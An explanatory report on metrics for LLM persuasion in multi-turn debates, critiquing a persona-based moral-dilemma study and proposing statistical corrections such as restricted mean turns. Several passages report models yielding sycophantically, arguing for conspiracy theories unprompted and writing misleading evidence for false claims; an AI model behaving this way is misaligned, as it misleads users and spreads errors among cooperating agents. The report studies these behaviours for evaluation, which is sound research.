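# Measuring how persuasive language models are in multi-turn debates: consensus rate, self-alignment and efficiency

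## What a debate test of persuasion measures

In a debate test of persuasion, a large language model argues for several turns with another model or a person who starts from a different position. The experimenter records both positions before the debate, tracks them during it, and checks which participants have changed position by the end.

Persuasion here means changing another party's attitude, belief or behaviour through communication. Scholars define its limits slightly differently. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on the subject, uses the word for influence that works through the other party's thinking and that the other party could in principle resist. This definition excludes coercion but includes both open argument and manipulation, which means covertly exploiting weaknesses in how someone decides. The review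 groups the two partly because real attempts at persuasion mix them. For example, a speaker who mentions only the favourable facts hasn't lied, but hasn't argued quite openly either. A debate test is equally broad, so a change of mind counts the same whether it follows a sound argument or a misleading one.

Definitions of persuasion also differ on whether it requires intent. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence, which would make a failed effort persuasion too. Defining it by the change is more practical for language models, because an experimenter can record a changed answer without settling whether models have intentions or beliefs, which philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about. The change-based definition lists attitude, belief and behaviour separately because,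 at least in people, they don't always change together. In the experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the AI conversations that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that shifted behaviour most.

### One short debate

Suppose a man stays away from an old friend's wedding because the friend never repaid a loan. Two models, A and B, rate who is more to blame on a scale from 1 (clearly the man) to 5 (clearly the friend), with 3 for equal blame. Before seeing anything from each other, A answers 2 and B answers 4. They then debate, each writing one message per turn followed by a new rating.

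| | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 2 | 4 |
| After turn 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After turn 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After turn 3 | 4 | 4 |

In turn 1, B argues that the friend had two years to pay and never mentioned the money. A objects that a wedding is no place to collect a debt. In turn 2, B answers that the man had written beforehand and offered to talk but got no reply. A then moves to 3. By turn 3, both are at 4 and the debate stops.

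The top row holds the starting positions. Every number in the table is a stated position, the answer a debater gives when asked, which may differ from what it would say or do elsewhere. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), a study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), likewise cautions that an agent's expressed stance need not reflect a real change in belief. A and B are both called debaters because both argue and both may change position. Other tests assign fixed roles, in which a persuader tries to change the position of a target ("persuadee" in many papers), and the result depends only on the target's ratings.

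Five-point scales like this one are common in the field. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) built an automated test with a persuader and a target, in which the target rates a claim from 1 ("completely oppose") through 3 ("neutral") to 5 ("completely support"). A scale like this records partial shifts in opinion, such as a move from 4 to 5, that a yes-or-no question would miss. Following older social science, Bozdag and colleagues count strengthening a view someone already holds as persuasion. When a question has a fixed set of separate answers, there are no partial shifts to record, so researchers use a simpler criterion. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), for example, the persuader succeeds if the target adopts its answer.

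How one describes the outcome of the wedding debate depends on which of four things one wants to know.

The two sides agreed at 4. They would also have agreed if both had ended at 2, or if both had ended at 3, a compromise that neither side started from. Agreement alone does not distinguish these three outcomes.

A moved from 2 to 4, while B stayed at 4. Here B held its view and also persuaded A, but a model can hold its view without persuading its opponent. If the debate had reached its turn limit with A still at 2 and B still at 4 (a deadlock), B would have held its view just as firmly without persuading A.

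We can't tell from the table whether B's argument changed A's rating. A's ratings may vary between requests, so that asking again would have produced a 3 without any debate. A may have moved towards B's 4 after seeing it, regardless of the reasons B gave. Or A may be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with whoever it is talking to, whatever the merits of what they say. A sycophantic A would have ended up at 4 even if B's argument had been much worse.

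The numbers in the table don't show whether the final answer was right. The wedding question has no established correct answer. But suppose A and B had instead debated whether Canada is part of the United Kingdom, which is one of the false claims that Bozdag and colleagues had models argue for, and a high rating meant agreement. The numbers could be the same, and B would look just as persuasive, even though A would have given up a correct answer for a wrong one.

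### The three scores

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses three scores to summarize many such debates. The consensus rate is the share of all debates that end with both sides giving the same answer. The self-alignment rate is the share of those consensus debates in which a given debater's final answer matches its starting position. Efficiency is the average number of turns to consensus, counting only the debates that reach it, so a lower score is better.

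The wedding debate would be recorded as one consensus, reached after three turns and self-aligned for B but not for A. The consensus rate measures how often debaters agree, and the self-alignment rate largely shows who moved. Liu and colleagues found that the two rates can diverge, because some simulated personalities that agreed less often were more likely to keep their own view when they did agree. Neither rate shows whether the argument caused the change of view, which takes extra runs as controls, or whether the answer was right, which takes an answer key. "Efficiency" is a rather flattering name, since a model that always gives in at the first objection helps produce an excellent efficiency score.

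### Why the debate has several turns

A cheaper test would be to send the target one message and ask for its rating again. Bozdag and colleagues ran both single-message and multi-turn tests. In the single-message test, the target stated its position, the persuader sent one message, and the target gave its final decision. In the multi-turn test, the persuader could send up to four messages. Because of the extra cost, they dropped Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus as persuaders from the multi-turn test.

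On subjective claims, the persuaders moved their targets further in longer conversations, though most of the movement came from the first two messages. The ranking of the persuaders by strength barely changed, but the ranking of the targets shifted. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the hardest to move with a single message, but over a longer conversation it moved more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the easiest to move. These models are now old, and their names matter less than the finding that one message was roughly enough to rank these persuaders but would have given a misleading ranking of the targets.

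One possible reason is that a target's first reply usually contains an objection, which a persuader with only one message can't answer. In the wedding debate, A was still at 2 after the first turn, so a one-message test would have recorded no persuasion.

In longer conversations both sides can change position, sometimes even in tests meant to change only the target's. Bozdag and colleagues noticed that targets' agreement with false claims often dropped at the last step, when the experimenters reminded the target of the original claim and asked for a final decision. Their explanation is that strong targets had been winning the argument. The weaker persuader had drifted towards the target's view, and the target had been rating its agreement with that new position instead of the original claim. But they also read such reversals as a sign of sycophancy, where a target goes along under conversational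 pressure and reverts once the pressure is off. You can't tell from the ratings alone whether the persuader or the target gave way, so someone has to read the transcripts.

### Capability, susceptibility and propensity

When A moves from 2 to 4, B may be a skilled persuader or A may be easy to persuade. Telling which requires many debates, with each persuader facing a range of targets and each target a range of persuaders. Capability is then how far a persuader can move others when it tries, and susceptibility is how far a target moves on average across persuaders.

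Bozdag and colleagues tested their models as both persuaders and targets. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, were about equally effective as persuaders, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to persuasion when the claim was false. An earlier study of moral choices, *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), found that models differed far more in susceptibility than in ability to persuade. Two of the models abandoned their original choice in almost half of the morally ambiguous scenarios, while persuasion mostly failed in the clear-cut ones. If that holds for newer models, a persuader's score depends heavily on which target it faced and how open the question was, so a score quoted without those details is hard to interpret.

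Propensity is a model's tendency to persuade when nobody has asked it to. A debate test reveals little about it, because the instructions call for argument from the start. Researchers instead look for attempts to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) count any text with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds, because an argument that fails with one listener may work on another. They instructed their models to persuade, so their results measure willingness to comply. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, without that instruction. It still argued for conspiracy theories in 23% of cases, and this rose to 59% after further training on persuasive but truthful arguments about harmless topics.

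How common unprompted persuasion appears depends on what counts as persuasion. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) audited five models and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of the everyday conversations it examined. Most of these techniques were appeals to logic or numbers, which are difficult to avoid when giving reasoned advice. The finding is therefore a stronger reason to use the word "persuasion" carefully than to think the models were pushing anything.

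A model's unwillingness to persuade can also hide its ability to do so. In one task, Dementaviciute and colleagues asked fifteen models to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false claim. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs, which count as failures to persuade. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the target 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. Its overall score alone would therefore understate its ability to persuade. Willingness to manipulate can also be mistaken for skill. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with human participants, found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

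### Why anyone wants the scores

The most obvious worry about persuasive language models is misuse. They can supply political campaigns and fraudsters with persuasion cheaply, around the clock, and with replies fitted to each listener. Jones and Bergen list criminal fraud and political misinformation among the main risks in the journal version of their review, *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), alongside autonomous systems that pursue goals of their own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI models moved people's opinions further than human persuaders did in text conversations. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation, which requires some kind of measurement.

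The other worry is that models will persuade each other of errors, with no human involved. Developers increasingly have models work in groups, passing results to one another and resolving disagreements. If one model is wrong but persuasive, and the others are easily persuaded, the group can settle on the error after what looks like a thorough discussion. A high consensus rate would then look like good teamwork. Training models to hold their positions could help prevent this, but it could also make a model that is wrong harder to correct. Bozdag and colleagues therefore want models that resist harmful influence but still yield to a justified reason. To show whether a model does this, a test has to record which arguments change its position, as well as how far the position moves.

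## The debates in which the three scores were introduced

Liu and colleagues devised the three scores to compare personas, the characters a model is told to play. They wanted to know whether a model's moral judgements change when it answers as, say, a 60-year-old Nigerian woman with authoritarian-left politics, and whether some personas do better in an argument than others. They weren't trying to rank models by persuasive power, which explains several choices that would look odd in a test built for that purpose.

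The study first appeared in June 2025 and came out that November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It covers GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, both from April 2025. All four models are old by late 2026 standards, so the study's design is now more useful than its scores.

### Dilemmas without an answer key

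The dilemmas come from Scruples, a collection of real-life disputes from the forum site Reddit, with people's judgements of who was in the wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only disputes that split the annotators evenly, with more than five blaming the person telling the story and the same number blaming the others involved. They used 131 of these, all about relationships, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as a first-person account of about 200 words.

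The even split suits a debate test because neither side starts with an obviously better case, and a debater that gives way isn't just admitting a clear mistake. But it also means nobody can check whether a debate ended on the better answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that winning a debate doesn't always imply being morally correct. The choice of dilemmas probably also raises the consensus rate. In the earlier study of moral choices, persuasion mostly failed when a scenario was clear-cut, so questions where people agree about the answer would probably produce more deadlocks.

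The dilemmas may not have been balanced for the models. The annotators split evenly over the original posts, but a 200-word summary could tilt a case by dropping one mitigating detail. On a scale from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are to blame), the average rating in every persona group fell on the side that blamed the narrator for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Without any persona, the averages were 2.63 for Claude, 2.61 for Llama and 3.15 for Qwen. A debater that starts out blaming the narrator may therefore have an advantage unrelated to its persona or its arguments, because its opponent runs on a model that leans the same way.

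Scruples also contains no demographic information about the people who made the judgements, though Reddit's users are disproportionately Western, educated and well off. An even split among these annotators may not hold in other populations.

### Building the personas

Each persona combines six attributes.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Age | 20 to 60, in steps of ten |
| Gender | female, male or non-binary |
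| Country | Brazil, China, France, India, Nigeria or the United States |
| Social class | lower, middle, upper |
| Political ideology | libertarian or authoritarian, each combined with left or right |
| Personality | one of the Big Five traits set to high or low, the other four neutral |

The Big Five is a standard psychological model of personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Setting one trait at a time to high or low gives ten personality profiles, and the whole table allows 10,800 combinations. Liu and colleagues drew 500 of these combinations at random and put each persona's attributes into an instruction for the model to speak entirely from that perspective.

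For most attributes the model received only a label, such as "middle class", but for personality it also received a paragraph of description. These paragraphs describe the highly agreeable persona as someone who values cooperation and modesty, listens well and puts others first. They describe the persona low in agreeableness as selfish, arrogant and distrustful, and the one low in extraversion as submissive. These descriptions are close to instructions about how to behave in a disagreement. If the agreeable persona then reaches agreement more often, that mainly shows the model can follow a description.

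The descriptions also mix personality with politics. High openness comes with liberal views, and low openness with conservative views and little intellect. A persona could therefore have an authoritarian-right ideology label and a personality paragraph that describes it as liberal. This makes it hard to separate the effects of openness and ideology, both of which feature in the study's main findings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some personas may encode harmful stereotypes, such as linking ideology with moral rigidity.

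### How a debate ran

First, each persona judged the dilemmas alone. It was instructed to act as an impartial observer from outside the situation, write about 250 words of reasoning that reflected every aspect of its identity, and then give a rating from 1 to 5, where 3 meant neutral or undecided. This rating was the debater's starting position.

For each dilemma, Liu and colleagues then listed all the pairs of personas whose ratings differed and picked ten at random, so a full run over the 131 dilemmas has 1,310 debates. The two debaters alternated for up to five turns, stopping early if they agreed. On its turn, a debater read the other's latest response, decided whether to change its rating, and justified the decision in about 200 words before giving a number. Shuffling which persona spoke first made no significant difference to confidence or consensus in the two models they checked, GPT-4o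 and Llama 4 Maverick.

A persona with unusual judgements disagrees with more of the others, so choosing pairs by their disagreement puts it in the pool of possible pairs more often. Personas low in agreeableness filled 13.0% of the places in that pool and personas low in extraversion filled 7.9%, compared with 10% if the shares had been equal. Chance in drawing the 500 may explain part of the gap. If the sampled debates had the same proportions, a run of 1,310 debates would include about 340 appearances by the first group and about 206 by the second. The self-alignment rate is calculated from even fewer appearances because it excludes deadlocks.

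The wording of the instruction probably matters more than the other details of the debate setup. The prompt presented updating and retaining a rating as equally acceptable: "Either choice is fine; intellectual honesty matters more than consistency." It did not tell the debaters to persuade each other. A debater that kept its rating for five turns therefore followed the instruction just as well as one that abandoned it immediately.

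So the scores describe what happens when two characters explain their judgements to each other. They don't measure how far a model could move an opponent if it tried, which is capability in the previous section's terms. They aren't a clean measure of propensity either, because the format requires each debater to keep justifying itself to someone who disagrees. The second half of the prompt's sentence may even encourage a wavering debater to change position, because it puts honesty above consistency. With the same models and dilemmas, a prompt that told both sides to defend their view would very likely produce more deadlocks.

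Liu and colleagues define consensus ambiguously, as "similar" ratings in one place and "identical" ratings in another. The difference is large on a five-point scale. If ratings one point apart counted as similar, a pair that started at 2 and 3 would agree before either had read anything from the other. This report uses the stricter definition, which requires identical ratings.

The limit on debate length is also ambiguous, since the authors call it both five "turns" and five "rounds". The debaters exchange five messages in total if a turn is one message, with one side speaking three times and the other twice, or ten if a round is one message from each side. A longer debate gives them more chances to agree, so the consensus rate depends on which limit was used, and an efficiency of 3 could mean three messages or six. The authors wrote that they planned to release the dataset once the paper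 was accepted. Checking the code that stops a debate, or complete transcripts with their ratings, would be the quickest way to settle both questions. Anyone who repeats the study without these should state which readings they chose.

### Why these three scores

Liu and colleagues give a separate reason for each score. They include the consensus rate because they regard moral convergence as "a key aim in deliberation and democratic theory". On this view, people who reason together about a hard case should sometimes end up closer to agreement, and a test of moral debate should record whether they do.

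The authors say that the self-alignment rate reflects "success against an opposing view", which suits debates where the aim is to persuade as well as to reason. They include efficiency to measure how much effort it takes to reach agreement.

The first and second reasons conflict. Someone who cares about deliberation should be pleased when a debater changes its mind for a good reason, but that change lowers the debater's self-alignment rate. Neither reason is wrong, but they belong to different activities, and the instruction about intellectual honesty fits the first much better than the second.

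An earlier version of the paper had four scores: stance shifts, win rate, consensus rate and efficiency. The later version replaces the win rate with the self-alignment rate, and the justification is almost word for word the same. The new name is better because "win" suggests that the debater earned the result, but a debater can keep its rating while its opponent changes its own to match for reasons unrelated to anything the debater wrote.

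The loss of stance shifts is more regrettable, because that score captured changes in an individual debater's view that the remaining three can miss altogether. Suppose one debater moves from 1 to 3 while the other stays at 5, and the debate then reaches its limit. The first debater has moved half the scale, but the debate counts as a deadlock and contributes nothing to self-alignment or efficiency.

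### Which personas agreed, and on whose terms

Political ideology and personality had the strongest influence on the starting positions and the outcomes. Personas with liberal politics or high openness reached consensus more often than others. Efficiency hardly varied between persona groups, so the earlier version of the paper left it out of the main comparison.

Some personas that scored low on consensus rate scored high on self-alignment rate. Liu and colleagues remark that personas with high consensus rates tend to be easier to persuade, which is enough to explain why the two scores differed. A debater that gives way by the second turn reaches a consensus nearly every time, but on its opponent's answer. A stubborn debater deadlocks more often, and when it does reach agreement, it is usually because the opponent changed its answer.

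That remark should change how one reads the paper's headline claim. According to the published abstract, persuasive success varies across traits, "with liberal and open personalities reaching higher consensus". If those personas agree more often partly because they yield more easily, their consensus rate partly measures susceptibility, and calling it persuasive success gets the direction of influence backwards. The abstract of the earlier version also included a claim that these personalities had higher win rates, but the published abstract has only the claim about agreement.

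The earlier version, which covered only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, reports many more differences between groups. Personas aged 40 were less persuasive than those aged 20 or 60. Male personas were more persuasive than the others, though non-binary ones took the fewest turns to agree. Brazilian and French personas did better than Indian ones, and middle-class personas did better than lower-class and upper-class ones. High agreeableness and extraversion were associated with better scores, while low conscientiousness and high neuroticism were associated with worse ones.

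The authors match almost every one of these results to a finding about people. They suggest, for example, that middle-class personas do well because people in the middle of the social scale are better at balancing assertiveness with concern for others. These matches are weak evidence that the models reproduce human psychology, because the research literature is large enough to contain a precedent for most patterns, including the opposite results. The model may also have learned from its training text how people expect a middle-class Brazilian or an anxious person to argue, and imitated that.

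Liu and colleagues point out another weakness in the country results, which is that all the prompts and debates were in English. A "Brazilian" persona is therefore a model writing in English, given a one-word description of where it lives. They also caution that 500 personas may not represent the full range of combinations of traits, let alone how these traits occur together in real populations.

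Testing whether a trait makes a debater more persuasive requires changing only that trait while keeping the opponent, the dilemma and both starting positions the same. Random pairing achieves this on average for attributes like gender, which probably have little effect on where a persona starts. It works less well for ideology and personality, because these shape the starting positions, which determine which opponents a persona meets and how far apart the two begin.

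### Ratings grew more certain as the appeals grew weaker

Liu and colleagues also tracked how confident the models were in their ratings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including the number it gives as its rating. The researchers recorded the logarithm of that number's probability, which is 0 for complete certainty and becomes more negative as certainty drops. They compared the value before the debate with the value at the end, whether or not the debaters had reached consensus.

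In most persona groups, the average log probability of the chosen rating rose from between −0.25 and −0.30 to −0.01, so the typical probability went from roughly 76% to 99%. It rose whether or not the debater had changed its choice. A debater that moved from 2 to 4, for example, would typically finish with a higher probability on 4 than it had first put on 2. The higher probability doesn't necessarily mean the debater was more convinced, because the model writes its reasoning before the rating and the reasoning may already indicate the number.

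The differences between personas were small by comparison, and they don't fit the written description well. The earlier version describes libertarian-left personas as the most confident and authoritarian-right personas as performing poorly on confidence. Yet in the table of log probabilities, the authoritarian-right personas start out more confident, at −0.22 (about 80%) against −0.30 (about 74%) for the libertarian-left ones. By the last turn both are at −0.01. The description may be based on another set of answers or another measure of confidence. Until that is clear, only the overall rise in confidence is worth relying on.

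Liu and colleagues scored the debaters' texts for Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: appeals to the speaker's credibility (ethos), to emotion (pathos) and to reasoning (logos). While confidence rose, all three scores generally fell between the first response and the last, with emotion falling most and reasoning least. For male personas, for example, the average score fell from 2.94 to 2.70 for emotion, from 2.60 to 2.43 for credibility and from 3.45 to 3.32 for reasoning. Some personality profiles were exceptions. Highly conscientious personas appealed to credibility as much at the end as at the start, and highly agreeable ones kept up their emotional appeals while their appeals to reasoning fell.

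The authors interpret the decline as a sign of more tempered argument, and elsewhere as a sign of weaker persuasive strategies. A simpler explanation is that the first and last texts respond to different prompts. The first prompt calls for 250 words that reflect every aspect of the persona's identity, which encourages a debater to mention its age, background and feelings about the story. The later one calls for 200 words on whether to update or retain a number. That change would make the writing somewhat less colourful even if the debate had no effect on how the models argue.

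## Calculating the three scores and reading them together

The three scores summarize how a set of debates ended. Suppose debaters A and B hold *N* debates, starting each one from different positions. Let *a* be the number of debates that end in consensus on A's starting position, *b* the number that end in consensus on B's, and *m* the number that end in a compromise. Then *C* = *a* + *b* + *m* debates reach consensus, and the other *N* − *C* end in deadlock.

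| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Consensus rate | *C*/*N* |
| Self-alignment rate | *a*/*C* for A, *b*/*C* for B |
| Overall win rate | *a*/*N* for A, *b*/*N* for B |

Here, "win" and "lose" describe only where a debate ends. A debater wins when the debate ends in consensus on its own starting position and loses when the consensus is on its opponent's.

The formulas only work if every debate starts in disagreement. Otherwise, two debaters who both began at 3 and stayed there would count as a consensus and a win for both. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) calculate the consensus rate only over the questions that their models first answered differently. They identify these questions separately for each version of their prompt, because a prompt can change the first answers too. Two consensus rates from the same question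 set may therefore be based on different questions.

### Self-alignment is a share of the wins

A consensus can't match two different starting positions, so each one is a win for A, a win for B or a compromise. Adding the two self-alignment rates gives

*a*/*C* + *b*/*C* = (*C* − *m*)/*C* = 1 − *m*/*C*

Averaged over the two seats, the self-alignment rate is half the share of agreements that are not compromises, so it can't exceed 50%. The same limit applies to a whole tournament if debaters are weighted by the number of consensus debates they took part in. If one group of personas has a rate of 60%, the other debaters must average below 50%. A rate of 45% is exactly average when a tenth of the agreements are compromises, though it may look poor.

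A self-alignment rate measures how the debaters divided the wins, so it depends on who else was in the pool. In the extreme case, where a model debates copies of itself, its average over both seats is ½(1 − *m*/*C*) however persuasive it is, so the average only reflects how often the copies compromise. In the persona study, both debaters in a debate ran on the same model. A researcher could use those debates to compare personas within GPT-4o, but couldn't use the average self-alignment rate of all GPT-4o debaters to tell whether GPT-4o is more persuasive than Llama 4 Maverick.

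An average self-alignment above one half would show that Liu and colleagues counted merely "similar" ratings as consensus, because both debaters can be self-aligned in the same debate only under that looser definition.

Even when two different models debate, results from a single pairing can't separate persuasive skill from susceptibility. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect that they had first answered differently. DeepSeek-R1 accepted Qwen3's answer more often than Qwen3 accepted DeepSeek-R1's. The paper concludes that DeepSeek-R1 is more susceptible to persuasion and that Qwen3 seems better at persuading, but it draws both conclusions from that one difference.

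The agreed answer in the *m* debates, called a "compromise", may not lie between the two starting positions. If debaters who start at 2 and 3 agree on a new answer, it has to lie outside their original range, because there is no rating between them. This may happen with wider gaps too. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some families of language models move outside the range of starting opinions, which the standard mathematical models of how groups form opinions don't allow. A report should therefore give the number of compromises that fell between the two starting positions.

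### Holding firm in a deadlock earns nothing

A debater that never changes its rating might see its opponents give way in 10 of 100 debates, with the other 90 ending in deadlock. Its self-alignment rate would be 10/10, or 100%. If no opponent had given way, the rate would be 0/0, which is undefined. In either case, the score is unaffected by the 90 debates in which the debater held its position against five turns of argument.

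The overall win rate puts the deadlocks back into the denominator, and this debater gets 10%. It is the product of the two other rates:

*a*/*N* = (*C*/*N*) × (*a*/*C*)

But it still gives no credit for keeping a position, because a deadlock lowers it exactly as much as a loss. None of the three original scores measures how well a debater keeps its own stated view. The right figure for that is the share of all debates, including deadlocks, in which the debater's final answer matches its starting position. For the immovable debater, that share is 100%.

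Multiplying the consensus rate by self-alignment gives the overall win rate, which helps in interpreting the persona results. According to Liu and colleagues, libertarian-right personas combined a high consensus rate with undiminished self-alignment, so their overall win rate must also have been good. Personas low in openness or agreeableness reached agreement less often but were more self-aligned when they did, so the product is needed to tell whether they won more or fewer debates.

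A score calculated as a share of consensus debates can also fall while the outcome it counts becomes more common. Shen and colleagues had three open models debate 1,000 exam questions. When the prompt told the models to go against each other, they reached consensus on 33.8% of the questions that had started in disagreement, and 66.9% of those consensuses were correct. When it told them to follow each other's lead, the consensus rate rose to 76.9% and the correct share fell to 58.4%. Correct consensuses therefore rose from about 23% to 45% of the questions that had started in disagreement.

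Multiplying the rates gives the share of all initial disagreements that ended in correct or wrong consensus, which neither rate shows alone. Correct consensus rose from about 23% to 45% of these disagreements, and wrong consensus rose from 11% to 32%.

### Two models with opposite rankings

In this invented example, models X and Y each debate the same opponent on the same 100 dilemmas, once per dilemma, with a limit of five turns per debate.

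| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 32 | 28 |
| Losses | 40 | 8 |
| Compromises | 8 | 4 |
| Deadlocks | 20 | 60 |
| Consensus rate | 80% | 40% |
| Self-alignment rate | 32/80 = 40% | 28/40 = 70% |
| Overall win rate | 32% | 28% |
| Wins minus losses | −8 | +20 |

X leads on consensus and overall wins, while Y leads on self-alignment and wins minus losses, so someone advertising either model could cite two accurate figures in its favour.

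The counts of wins and losses explain the disagreement. X and Y won the opponent over completely about equally often, 32 and 28 times, but X adopted the opponent's position 40 times and Y only 8 times. X's high consensus rate therefore comes mostly from its own concessions.

Medical statisticians have a similar problem with the "win ratio", which omits ties just as self-alignment omits deadlocks. Some heart trials calculate it by comparing the outcome of every treated patient with that of every untreated one, then dividing the treated patients' wins by their losses. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) recommends also reporting the difference between the percentages of wins and losses. In one trial of a heart valve procedure, the ratio was 1.87 and 11.7% of the pairs were ties, so the difference was 26.8 percentage points. With 80% ties, the same ratio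 would have given a difference of only about 6 points.

*Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* instead favors changing the ratio itself by adding half of the ties to each side before dividing, which lowers the result of another heart trial from 1.48 to 1.28. Pocock and colleagues reject this version because they think it lacks insight. For debates, I prefer the plain difference, because counting each deadlock as half a win would reward a persuader for failing to persuade anyone.

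Readers still need to see the two percentages alongside the difference. Y's +20 could also have come from 60 wins and 40 losses, in which case Y would be much more persuasive but also much easier to persuade. Wins matter most for judging how well a model could persuade others, while losses help judge the risk that it will absorb other models' errors.

### Efficiency leaves out the slowest debates

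Now suppose X takes 2.5 turns on average to reach consensus and Y takes 1.5. Y has the better efficiency score, but its average covers only the 40 debates that reached consensus and excludes the 60 that used all five turns without agreement.

A simple correction counts every deadlock at the turn limit, *L*:

average turns used = (*C* × average turns to consensus + (*N* − *C*) × *L*) / *N*

For X this is (80 × 2.5 + 20 × 5)/100 = 3.0 turns, and for Y it is (40 × 1.5 + 60 × 5)/100 = 3.6 turns. This reverses the order, so X now averages fewer turns than Y.

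If a debate is deadlocked at turn five, we know only that consensus would have taken more than five turns, if it had come at all. Statisticians call this observation right-censored. The standard medical example is a patient who is still alive when a study ends, so researchers know only that the patient's survival time is longer than the study. Excluding deadlocks makes debaters look quicker to agree, just as excluding surviving patients would make a disease look deadlier than it is.

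The corrected average has an established counterpart in medicine, which *Restricted mean survival time* defines as the mean of each patient's survival time or the time limit, whichever is smaller. The corrected average includes only the turns that the debates used, so it doesn't require assuming that the deadlocked debates would have ended at turn six, or ever.

Researchers already apply these methods to language models. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) let models take a small reward immediately or wait up to 20 steps for a larger one, and counted the runs in which a model never gave in as censored. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) also counts a conversation as censored when the model keeps its correct answer through eight rounds of pressure.

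A single average still doesn't show when the agreements happened, so it is better to report the cumulative share of debates that have reached consensus by each turn. The following invented figures match the averages for X and Y.

| Consensus reached by | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 16% | 24% |
| Turn 2 | 44% | 36% |
| Turn 3 | 64% | 40% |
| Turn 4 | 76% | 40% |
| Turn 5 | 80% | 40% |

Y agrees more often at the first turn, but its curve flattens after turn 3, while X's keeps rising. The corrected average can be calculated from these columns by adding up the shares of debates still in disagreement before each turn, since a debate uses a turn only if it hasn't already ended. For X, that is 100% + 84% + 56% + 36% + 24%, or 3.0 turns.

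The comparison of average turns depends on the turn limit. If the debates had stopped after two turns, Y would have averaged 1.76 turns and X 1.84. With a limit of three, both would have averaged 2.40. Experimenters should therefore choose the limit before seeing the results, as *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* advises for medical studies.

The consensus rate depends on the limit too. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of models debated for twelve rounds, and 94–99% of the groups that started in disagreement ended unanimous. With a long enough limit, nearly every model in such a test would have a high consensus rate. According to *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), most of that agreement comes from models reconsidering or seeing each other's answers, which can happen without any argument.

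The curve can also show who won at each stage. Counting A's wins, B's wins and compromises separately by turn, and dividing each count by all *N* debates, gives three curves that add up to the consensus curve. Entering B's wins as censored debates in ordinary survival software would make A's curve too high, because the software would treat them as debates that A might still win.

### Debates about ambiguous requests

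Published debates show how much the deadlocks can matter. In *Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025), three small models discussed instructions for a robot, such as a request to put "a few" blocks in a bowl. One model led, and either said the instruction was clear or proposed a question to ask the user. The other two agreed or disagreed with reasons, and the leader revised its proposal until both agreed or five rounds had passed. Each model took a turn as leader.

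The group reached consensus in 98.3% of debates when Mistral-7B led, about 68% when Llama3-8B led, and about 67% when Gemma2-9B led. These percentages are consistent with 59, 41 and 40 agreements out of 60 debates per leader, so the gap between Llama and Gemma is probably a single debate.

Davila and colleagues also report that 64.4% of the agreements under Mistral came in round 2 and 45% of those under Gemma came in round 3. If every other agreement came in round 1, the average number of rounds to agreement would be 1.6 for Mistral and 1.9 for Gemma, the lowest averages possible. Counting each deadlock as five rounds raises these minimums to 1.7 and 2.9. The difference between them grows from about a quarter of a round to more than a full round, almost entirely because a third of Gemma's debates never ended in agreement.

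The study's summary table doesn't match these figures. It lists consensus rates of 90% for Mistral, 85% for Llama and 82% for Gemma, and an average of 1.5 rounds for Mistral, which is impossible if 64.4% of its agreements took two rounds. A full count of debates by round, with deadlocks as a separate category, would have made the problem obvious. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports its debates on moral dilemmas this way.

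Mistral's groups reached near-total consensus but recognized the ambiguity in 76.7% of cases, compared with 80% for Gemma working alone. The followers could agree in round 1 without having stated a position of their own, so some of these debates may never have contained a disagreement. The consensus rate is therefore hard to compare with one from debates that start in conflict, and a self-alignment rate can't be calculated for the followers.

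### Movement that the scores miss

Suppose A starts at 1 and B at 5, and after five turns they are at 3 and 4. A has moved two steps and B one, but the debate still counts as a deadlock, even though the gap between them has shrunk from four steps to one. In another debate, A starts at 3 and B at 4, and A moves up one step. This counts as a full consensus and a full win for B, although the total movement was one step, compared with three in the first debate.

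The remedy is to record how far each debater moved in every debate, however it ended. Raw step counts aren't quite comparable, because a debater at 4 can move up only one step. The normalized change in agreement accounts for this by dividing the movement by the largest movement possible.

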